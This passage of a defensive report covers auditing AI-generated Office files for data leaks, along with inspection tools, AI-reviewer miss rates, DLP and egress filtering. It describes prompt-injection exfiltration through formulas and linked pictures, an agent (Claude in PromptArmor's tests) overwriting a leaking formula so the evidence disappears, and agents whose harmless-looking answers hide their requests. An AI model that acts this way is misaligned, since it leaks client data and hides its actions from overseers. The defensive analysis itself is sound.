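1. **Identify the file.** The script checks that the file really is an Excel workbook and computes a hash, a short code that identifies this exact version. If it can't read the file, for example because of encryption, it holds the file for a person to examine.
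2. **List the parts.** It records everything in the archive with its type and size, including parts that no relationship points to.
3. **List external references.** It records every relationship marked as external, with the full address, and searches the other parts for web addresses.
4. **List formulas.** It includes formulas in named ranges and formatting rules, and flags any function that isn't on the company's permitted list.
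5. **List hidden items.** It records all sheets and whether each is visible, along with hidden rows and columns, stored pivot rows, comments and file properties.
6. **Open embedded files.** It repeats the inspection on each one.

This can produce hundreds of entries, so the script compares them with an approved template. If the template for quarterly reports has one sheet, an embedded logo and no pivot table, the script can reduce the list to a handful of differences, few enough that a person will read them.

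The script also has to compare the file with the task, because a report can match the template and still contain another client's figures. It can search the text for every name on the company's client list and flag any it finds other than the furniture maker's.

### What the tools find and miss

oletools is a free, open-source set of programs for analysing Office files, and dozens of malware-analysis services use it. Lagadec (2021), its author, recommends starting with oleid, which summarises a file's format, metadata, encryption, macros and external relationships. Another program, olevba, extracts macros and looks for suspicious commands in them. A third, oleobj, extracts embedded objects and detects links to outside objects and remote templates.

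The security product Cortex XSOAR automates this sequence. According to its *Microsoft Office File Enrichment*, it runs oleid first and the other two only if oleid finds macros or external relationships. That order makes sense for detecting malware, but a workbook with a hidden client list and no other problem would pass.

The published descriptions of oletools mention no check for hidden sheets, stored pivot rows, formulas that fetch from the web or linked pictures. The freight company should therefore test oletools on a file with a linked logo before relying on it. Lagadec (2024) describes oletools as a personal project that he develops in his spare time. The latest release, *oletools 0.60.2*, dates from July 2024.

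A company can fill many of the gaps with a short script. Using the Python library openpyxl, the script can read each relationship's type, target and target mode, and each sheet's visibility. It shouldn't rely on openpyxl alone, because the library doesn't load everything in a workbook. Microsoft's free Open XML SDK can also list external relationships, as *OpenXmlPartContainer.ExternalRelationships Property* documents. The SDK lists hyperlinks separately, so the script has to request both lists.

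NCC Group's *New sources of Microsoft Office metadata* introduces MetadataPlus, which extracts user names from comments and saved file paths.

Some editions of Excel include an add-in called Inquire. Microsoft's *Analyze a workbook with Spreadsheet Inquire* shows the add-in's report on a sample workbook with 98 formulas, two hidden sheets, one linked workbook and one data connection. Inquire can also compare two workbooks and, according to Microsoft's *Compare workbooks using Spreadsheet Inquire*, draw a map of the links between files. But Inquire works inside Excel, so someone has to open the suspect file first, and opening it could cause an outbound request.

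| Tool | Finds | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| oletools | Macros, embedded objects, linked objects, remote templates | No documented check for hidden sheets, pivot rows or network formulas |
| openpyxl with a script | Sheets, formulas, relationships | Content that the library doesn't load, such as drawn shapes |
| Open XML SDK with a script | Parts and external relationships | A programmer has to write each check |
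| MetadataPlus | User names, file paths, comments, external and image links | No documented check for hidden sheets or formulas |
| Inquire | Formulas, hidden sheets, linked workbooks, data connections | Opens the file in Excel; missing from some editions |

### Dynamic inspection

Reading a file doesn't always reveal what Office will do with it. For example, Lagadec explains that a file stores macros both as readable source code and in a ready-to-run form. Attackers replaced the source code with something harmless, and most analysis tools checked only the source code, while Office ran the ready-to-run version. The analysis tool olevba now compares the two.

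In a dynamic inspection, the company opens the file in an isolated environment and records the requests the file tries to make. The environment can be a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the company deletes afterwards. It should have the version of Office that the recipient probably uses, but no company accounts and no internet access.

A second virtual machine simulates the internet by answering and logging every request. Without those answers, Excel would fail to find the server and never send the full address, so the log wouldn't show what data it contained. For encrypted connections, the test computer also has to trust the simulated server's certificate.

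Office contacts Microsoft for its own purposes, so the tester first opens a blank workbook to see which network requests are normal. The tester then opens the real report, accepts every warning (because the client might), recalculates, updates the links and looks at each sheet. If an unexpected request appears, the tester can change a figure in the workbook and repeat the test. If the requested address changes, a formula is sending data. If the address stays the same, the tester still has to read it, since the agent may have typed the data into it.

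On the freight company's workbook, this test would find one request, for the logo. It would miss the client list and the stored pivot rows because they send nothing, so the static inspection is still necessary. The static inspection also catches formulas that make no request during the test, such as those that contact a server only when a certain cell has a certain value. Lagadec adds that malicious files can detect some test environments.

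### Calculation, preview and server processing

A test that finds nothing in desktop Excel doesn't cover the other programs that may handle the file. Calculation, preview and server processing can use different software with different rules, so each needs its own test.

| Event | Test | What the test doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Open and recalculate the file in each program the client may use | Other versions, and functions that update later |
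| Preview | Select the file in a file manager and an email program without opening it | Previews that a storage service makes |
| Server processing | Upload a harmless test file and watch for requests | The client's own email and storage services |

A company can't put Microsoft's servers in a virtual machine, so the last test has to use the real service. The test file contains made-up data and the same kinds of external reference as the report, all pointing to a server that the company controls. The tester shouldn't upload the real report, because it would leak if the channel works. In the *ReLeak* demonstration, Microsoft's servers took up to eight minutes, so the tester should leave the file on the service at least overnight.

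This test checks the storage service, so the company can repeat it every few months instead of for every report. But the company can't test the services its clients use, which is a good reason to ban all external references from outgoing files.

### Records of origin

To trace a leak to its cause, the company needs a record of how the agent made the file:

- the user's request and the name and version of the agent;
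- every source the agent read, with its version;
- every tool the agent used and every edit it made, with the time and the old and new content;
- the hash of the released file;
- the name of the person who approved the release, and the time.

The edit log needs to include full formulas because an agent can remove evidence from the final file, as Claude did when it overwrote the leaking formula in some of PromptArmor's tests. A log entry with the full formula would have shown the attacker's address and the data sent to it, while an entry listing only the range of cells Claude had edited wouldn't have helped much.

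The company should store the log outside the workbook, where the agent can't change it. Since the log may contain the same confidential figures as the sources, it needs the same access restrictions.

A hash ties the approval to one file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single cell produces a completely different result. If the account manager approves one version and an agent then changes it, the hashes won't match and the mail system can refuse to send it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on a similar problem, in which the action a user approves differs from the one an agent carries out. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one somebody approved, so the file could still be unsafe.

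### How well do people spot problems?

People miss many spreadsheet errors even when they are looking for them. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combined nine experiments in which over 1,000 participants found 60% of the errors on average. In one study of experienced developers, half of the 14 errors were each found by fewer than 40% of participants, and no participant found them all. In another study, experience with spreadsheets made people faster but didn't help them find more errors.

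In some of these experiments, researchers had planted the errors. Aurigemma and Panko instead used spreadsheets with 97 mistakes that students had made naturally. Other students found 54 of them, or 56%, while two automatic checkers, Excel's own and a product called Spreadsheet Professional, flagged almost none. In an earlier study, four other checkers had found between 27% and 84% of planted errors. The tools were different, but the gap suggests that companies may overestimate their inspections if they test them only with data they have hidden themselves.

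These studies concern wrong numbers and formulas, so the percentages don't carry over directly to hidden data. A hidden sheet is easier to find than a subtle formula mistake if the reviewer looks for it. The reviewers of the Northern Ireland police workbook didn't look for one because they were checking the table. If two reviewers each found 60% of problems independently, together they would find 84%, but people who use the same checklist tend to miss the same problems.

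Approval prompts give people less time and less information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

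Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic reviewer, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. But Anthropic's real users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that people pay more attention to decisions that are less frequent and easier to understand.

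People do better when a prompt describes the consequences in plain language, although the evidence comes from different tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated agent for a day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action approved 40% of these seven. They approved 88% of requests to phone an airport unnecessarily, but only 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling.

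Letting people set rules in advance made matters worse. Yan gave one group the options "allow", "ask" and "never" for four types of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A company's release rules should therefore settle the obvious cases, for example by never allowing stored pivot rows in a client report.

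*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest detection rate. In the study, 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed a problem, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and the user could check them quickly. For the account manager, such a warning could name the other clients whose data is in the report and link to the cells.

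### How well do AI reviewers detect leaks?

AI reviewers are much better than tired people at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of them in the experiment with 1,053 testers. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer missed 12% of artificial attacks, which included attempts to steal data, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had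 agreed to.

None of these tests measured whether an AI reviewer can find confidential data in a finished workbook, and no public test appears to have done so. In the design Anthropic describes, the reviewer doesn't check Claude's edits to files in its project folder, because users can check those edits themselves.

Text in the file can also mislead an AI reviewer that reads the whole file. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* reports that ChatGPT could read text formatted as hidden in a Word document and act on it. Planted text that made the agent that wrote the file add a client list could also lead the reviewer to conclude that the list belonged there.

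Anthropic reduces this risk by showing its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The reviewer doesn't see the files the agent read or the agent's explanations, so it can't always tell where a piece of data came from. That is a serious drawback in an audit, where the origin of the data is one of the main questions.

The freight company could instead have a fixed script inspect the file and compare it with the sources. The AI reviewer would then read the visible text for problems that a script can't recognise, such as a sentence that reveals another client's plans. The reviewer would have no network access, and it could add objections but not dismiss the script's findings. Planted text might still make the reviewer overlook a sentence, but it couldn't get the hidden sheet released.

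### An audit record for the example workbook

The record below covers the freight company's report. The names, dates and hashes are invented, and a real record would give each hash in full.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Quarterly report for the furniture maker, with its own shipments and costs only |
| Agent's sources | Internal workbook covering all clients; logo address supplied in the request |
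| File inspected | Version 1, hash 7c1e…a904, 6 October 2026 |
| Tests | Static inspection; calculation and preview in an isolated environment; latest server test from September |
| Edit log | Complete, stored on the company's server; no network formulas written or deleted |

| Finding in version 1 | Origin | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker's shipments and costs | Internal workbook | Release |
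| Hidden sheet with all clients and rates | Left over from the internal workbook | Block; delete the sheet |
| Visible totals that depend on the hidden sheet | Agent's formulas | Release as fixed values |
| Stored pivot rows for every client | Internal workbook | Block; replace the pivot table with fixed values |
| Linked logo, which caused one outbound request | Agent used the address in the request | Block; embed the approved copy |
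| Employee's name as author | Internal workbook | Block; replace with the company's name |
| Macros, embedded files, links to other workbooks | None found | No action |

| Release | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version 1 | Held |
| Version 2 | Rebuilt with the changes above; all tests repeated; no open findings |
| Hash of released file | e25b…390f |
| Approved by | M. Novak, account manager, 7 October 2026, 10:20 |
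| Sent to | The furniture maker's purchasing manager |

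## What do the security tools that offices already run cover?

Most offices already run software that blocks dangerous files and stops some confidential data from leaving. This software would catch few of the leaks in the freight company's report. Several of these tools protect a computer from files that arrive from outside, but an agent inside the company made the report. The tools that inspect outgoing data look mainly for recognisable content, such as card numbers, or for a label that a person or program has already applied.

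### Mark of the Web and Protected View

When someone downloads a file or saves an email attachment, Windows usually adds a tag called the Mark of the Web, which records that the file came from the internet. When Office opens a file with this tag, it blocks macros by default and normally uses Protected View, a read-only mode. Microsoft began to introduce the macro block in April 2022, according to its *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

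Protected View can delay an outbound request. Microsoft's *What is Protected View?* explains that Word doesn't download missing fonts from the internet in this mode. Protected View probably also delays requests for a linked logo or remote template. The delay ends when the reader clicks "Enable Editing", which also makes the file a trusted document.

Whether a file has the tag depends on how it reached the computer.

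| How the file reaches the computer | Mark of the Web |
|---|---|
| The user creates a workbook in Excel and an agent edits it | No |
| The user downloads the agent's finished file in a browser | Usually |
| The agent saves the file to OneDrive, and the sync program copies it to the laptop | No |
| The user opens the file from SharePoint with "Open in Desktop App" | No |
| The client saves the file from an email on a Windows computer | Usually |
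| Someone copies the file to a USB stick with the older FAT32 format | No |

Office therefore treats files from an agent that works inside Excel or saves to the company's cloud storage like an employee's own work. PromptArmor found that this is one of five circumstances in which Excel gives no warning. A file downloaded from an agent's website is more likely to have the tag, but a user who downloads ten such files a week will probably click "Enable Editing" on all of them.

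Files in another person's OneDrive fall under a separate rule and can open in Protected View even without the tag. But once the reader chooses to trust that person, later files from the same OneDrive open normally, including any that the person's agent makes.

By default, Excel doesn't use Protected View for CSV files from untrusted locations, even though formula injection relies on this format. A user or an administrator can switch on a setting to change this with little effort.

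Neither the tag nor Protected View stops a file from carrying hidden data. They protect the furniture maker's computer from the freight company's file, but the furniture maker can still unhide the client list in it.

### Office's rules for external content

Excel has separate settings for data connections, links to other workbooks and linked data types. Each setting can allow the content, ask the user (the default), or disable the content or its automatic updates. PowerPoint has no equivalent setting that applies to all presentations. The default blocking may not cover Word documents, although Microsoft elsewhere lists linked pictures, linked objects and media as blocked without naming the file types. A company that sends or receives Word reports should test the blocking with a harmless file.

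Administrators can set policies for everyone instead of leaving the choice to users. Microsoft's *Manage active content in Office documents* gives the order in which Office checks macros and other active content:

1. If the file is in a trusted location, Office opens it with the content enabled and checks nothing further.
2. Office applies the policies that administrators have set, first those from the cloud and then those from the company's own network.
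3. It applies the user's own settings.
4. If nothing has blocked the content, Office checks whether the user has trusted this document before.

Previously, a user's trust in a document overrode the administrator's policies. The new order, which Microsoft describes as a preview, corrects that, but a trusted folder still comes before every policy. An administrator who blocks a feature therefore also has to restrict trusted locations, or the block won't apply to a workbook in the finance team's trusted folder.

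Microsoft also confirms that users get no prompt when someone adds new active content to a document they already trust.

Administrators can also set a policy for Excel's WEBSERVICE function, and the recommended setting disables it but lets the user switch it back on. For the IMAGE function, PromptArmor advises companies to restrict linked data types for all Excel users. That should help, but PromptArmor doesn't say whether it retried its attack with the restriction in place.

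Microsoft also suggests that companies consider allowing active content in internal documents and blocking it in documents from the internet. This is good advice against malicious attachments, but it works badly for agents, because an internal workbook can contain a formula that an agent wrote after reading text that an attacker planted. A company would do better to allow active content only for employees who need it, such as analysts who use live share prices.

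In Google Sheets, an administrator can list the addresses that a spreadsheet's functions may contact. This control suits agents better because it applies no matter where the file came from or who wrote the formula.

### Mail scanning

A mail scanner compares attachments with known malware, and some services also open each attachment in a virtual machine to see what it does. The freight company's report would pass, because nothing in it harms a computer. The virtual machine might reveal the request for the logo, but many legitimate files load pictures from the web, so the request is little reason to block the report.

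Another weakness is that scanners concentrate on incoming mail. The furniture maker's scanner may well examine the report more closely than the freight company's does, but by then the client list has already left the freight company.

### What can DLP read?

Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive content in files and messages and blocks or reports its transfer. A company's rules specify where the software looks, what it looks for, and whether it records a transfer, blocks it or warns the user. Microsoft's version is part of Purview, its suite of data protection tools.

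DLP works best on content with a fixed form. A payment card number has a known length and a check digit, so software can recognise it anywhere in a document. Companies can add their own patterns and word lists, and some products have classifiers trained to recognise document types such as contracts. The next table applies this to content that the freight company's agent might put in a report.

| Content | Would DLP recognise it? |
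|---|---|
| A card number in a visible cell | Very probably |
| Another client's name in visible text | Yes, if the company has supplied a list of names |
| The same name in a hidden sheet or stored pivot rows | Only if the product reads those parts of the file |
| The same name in a picture | Only if the product recognises text in pictures |
| Another client's rate, without the name | Probably not, because it looks like any other number |
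| A sentence saying that the largest client pays a fifth less than average | Probably not |

DLP software may find data in a hidden sheet more easily than a human reviewer would. The sheet's text is in the same shared table as the visible text, so software that reads the whole archive would find it. No public test appears to measure how well DLP products find data in hidden sheets, pivot rows or embedded workbooks. A company can test its own product by writing a rule for the made-up words from the CDR test and emailing the uncleaned test file to an outside address it controls.

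Summaries are a harder problem because agents produce them as part of their normal work. An agent that condenses 5,000 rows into one paragraph may remove every pattern that data loss prevention (DLP) tools could recognise while keeping the information a competitor would want.

DLP also has to detect the transfer. Microsoft's software for laptops can monitor files that leave by certain routes, and Hoitingh (2026), in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview*, reports that it now covers file transfers over FTP and SFTP on managed Windows computers. A picture request from Excel isn't a file transfer, so a rule that monitors these transfers would probably miss it.

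Until recently, label-based rules on laptops missed even some ordinary transfers. *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Updates* (2026) notes that files packed inside an archive could bypass these rules. Microsoft planned to start closing that gap in August 2026. An employee who zipped several reports to make them easier to send could have bypassed the rules unintentionally.

### Rules written for people

A DLP policy that covers every employee may not cover any agents. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* warns that policies limited to users and groups "silently exclude" agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. An administrator has to add each agent by name or put it in a security group that the policy covers. An agent outside the policy doesn't appear in the DLP activity reports, so an administrator could easily assume it is behaving well when the policy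 isn't checking it.

Once a policy does cover an agent, it can block or record what the agent shares through email, Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint. But the agent doesn't detect blocks. If DLP stops a report that the freight company's agent emails, the agent may carry on and mark the task as finished. Microsoft makes the agent's owner responsible for monitoring the policy and understanding how a block affects later steps.

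Coverage also differs between Microsoft's own agents. Microsoft says that Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, can summarise a labelled file even if a DLP policy blocks Microsoft 365 Copilot from doing so. The agent checks only the permissions of the person asking, so the summary can reach others in the channel who aren't allowed to open the file.

DLP mostly controls what Copilot takes in. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced a change, scheduled for April 2026, that lets a policy stop Copilot from processing labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, including on a laptop. By November the same kind of policy also covered Copilot Cowork. This helps protect the freight company, because an agent that can't read the internal workbook can't leave the workbook's client list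 in a report. But the agent also can't use the workbook for legitimate reports unless someone first makes a smaller copy.

Hoitingh (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* on 1 December that DLP still didn't scan files uploaded to or linked in Copilot prompts. Microsoft had announced a preview of such scanning, and most of the features it presented at its November conference were due to enter preview in January 2027. Until that scanning is available, an employee can get around a block on the internal workbook by attaching it to the request, which is an ordinary thing to do.

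Independent tests are scarce and small. In the tutorial *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) built a policy and compared Copilot's answers before and after. He lists citations, file titles and prompt uploads as still leaking. The tutorial doesn't measure the policy across many files, but Bertram agrees with Hoitingh about uploads.

The block can also fail. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite DLP policies against it. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that Microsoft says it has addressed the error. The error didn't in itself show the emails to anyone new, because they were the users' own, but a summary can end up in a report that is sent to a client.

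Agents from companies other than Microsoft are harder to cover. Microsoft's laptop software can warn or block an employee who pastes card numbers into ChatGPT in a browser. An add-in such as Claude for Excel works inside the spreadsheet program, so a rule written for websites may not apply to it.

### Do labels pass from the source to the agent's file?

A DLP rule can stop any file with a certain sensitivity label from leaving the company, without interpreting the file's contents. Labels could therefore solve the problem of summaries, as long as the agent's file gets the label of the files it came from.

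Copilot in Word had passed on labels since early 2024, and Microsoft made this more common in 2026. Since 1 July 2026, files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generates receive the highest label found in the data it used, according to Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*. Kusenberg, a consultant, tested this by asking Copilot for a Word report based on invented data about a company takeover. The document was labelled "Highly Confidential", although he never touched the label menu. He tested one document in one format, so the result confirms that the feature exists but doesn't show how reliably it works.

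| Agent | Does a new file get the source's label? |
|---|---|
| Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook | Yes, with exceptions |
| Files generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes, since July 2026; the user gets a notice if Copilot can't apply the label |
| Copilot Cowork | Yes for Word, PowerPoint and Outlook; the documentation doesn't list Excel |
| Agents in Agent 365 | No, according to their documentation |
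| An agent that builds files with a Python library | Not unless its code adds the label |

Microsoft's Cowork documentation doesn't mention Excel, which matters because workbooks have the most places for hidden data. Microsoft's publications also contradict each other about Agent 365. The product documentation states that new content doesn't inherit labels, but Microsoft's guidance for organisations adopting agents describes inheritance as built in. The product documentation is more specific, so a company should assume that labels don't carry over until it has tested them. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* also tells administrators to validate inheritance.

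The exceptions affect common sources. Copilot doesn't pass on a label that belongs to a whole site or team rather than a file, and it doesn't recognise labels on Teams meetings and chats. It also can't apply a label that the organisation hasn't made available to the user. A new file inherits no label from an unlabelled source, and many old files are unlabelled. *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest* (Redmond, 2026) describes a policy that can add default labels to existing files in SharePoint, but each organisation can have only one such policy, and it covers ten sites.

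Label inheritance can also be too strict. Suppose the freight company labels its internal workbook "Internal only" and blocks outgoing files with that label. A Word report for the furniture maker would inherit the label even if it contained only the furniture maker's own shipments, because Copilot bases the label on the sources, not the content. The account manager would have to lower the label to send the report, which Microsoft allows. If he has to do this for every correct report, he will probably do it for the one with the client list too. A second person could approve each change, or the agent could start from a separate file of the client's own records, which wouldn't need the stricter label.

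Some labels also encrypt the file so only named people can open it. This is the strongest protection a label offers, because it still works after someone forwards the file. A company can also let employees view a file but not copy from it, which prevents Copilot from summarising it for them. But encryption doesn't hide anything from an authorised reader, so it wouldn't keep the client list from the furniture maker.

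Microsoft now also marks text and files that its AI produces, as Microsoft (2026) described in November. The mark records that AI was involved, so it could help a company find agents' files to inspect, but it doesn't show how confidential they are.

### Filtering outgoing traffic

A web filter or firewall checks requests as they leave the company's network or a managed laptop. It can block known bad addresses or allow only approved ones. Because it works the same way wherever the file came from, it can block a request made by a formula even in a workbook that Excel trusts.

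Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested several defences against an agent that sends out data itself in *Silent Egress*. The eBay researchers ran a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on their own computers. They gave the agent made-up secrets and asked it to summarise a web page containing planted instructions. The agent sent a request to the researchers' collecting server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). It sent none in 120 runs with harmless pages.

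In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's visible answer was harmless, so a safety check that read only the answer would have found nothing. The same thing happened in the Claude for Excel demonstration. A company whose agent makes office files therefore has to check the files and the network requests as well as the chat.

The 88% is less informative about current products, because Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy by giving the agent minimal instructions and putting the secrets directly in front of it. The 95% depends less on those choices, because an agent's answer and its requests are separate outputs, so the answer can look normal whatever the requests contain.

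They then compared defences, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Telling the agent to ignore instructions in web pages | 67% |
| Marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% |
| Allowing only approved addresses | 0% |
| Blocking addresses that contain sensitive words | 0% |

The result for approved addresses is convincing. The agent tried to send the data in all 30 runs, and the filter stopped every attempt because the server wasn't on the list. The result for sensitive words is harder to interpret. The filter caught an attempt in only 23% of runs, and Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reworded the secrets. But reworded secrets should have got past the filter, and the researchers counted no leaks. This experiment is therefore not a good reason to rely on a word filter.

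A list of approved addresses can still let data out, because an approved site may pass it on to another. Lan and colleagues warn about this, and it happened in one of the *ReLeak* demonstrations, where the request went through Microsoft's Bing. A strict list is also impractical for a whole office, since employees need to visit unfamiliar websites. It is more realistic for an agent's sandbox, or for Excel alone, which rarely needs to contact many outside servers.

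Reading the data inside a request is more intrusive, because most web traffic is encrypted and the company has to decrypt its employees' traffic. Without decryption, a filter can normally identify the server a computer contacts but can't read the full address, where the data would be. Hoitingh advises companies that plan to inspect traffic to all websites to settle privacy questions early, including with works councils, which represent employees in some countries. A narrower Microsoft feature, in preview according to a change log that Devicebase republishes, checks traffic to AI apps that the company doesn't manage, but only for files.

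No filter at the freight company can stop a request from the client's computer or from a storage provider's servers.

### Which leaks do the tools cover?

The table assumes that an agent made the file inside the company and that the company has set up each tool. "Covered" means the tool normally stops the leak. A judgement without a named source is an inference from how the tool works. Labels count as "partly" where a rule blocks labelled files, because not every agent passes the label on.

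| Leak route | Protected View | Office policies | Mail scanning | DLP | Labels | Traffic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula that fetches from the web | Partly: Microsoft | Partly: PromptArmor | Unknown | Unknown | Not covered | Partly: Lan and colleagues |
| Linked picture or remote template | Partly: Microsoft | Partly: Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Not covered | Partly: Lan and colleagues |
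| Request by a storage provider's servers | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unknown | Unknown | Not covered: Cato Networks |
| Card number in visible text | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered: Microsoft | Partly: Microsoft | Not covered |
| Hidden sheet or stored pivot rows | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unknown | Partly: Microsoft | Not covered |
| Author's name and other metadata | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unknown | Partly: Microsoft | Not covered |
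| Summary of confidential data | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly | Partly: Kusenberg | Not covered |
| Message hidden in the wording | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly: Kusenberg | Not covered |
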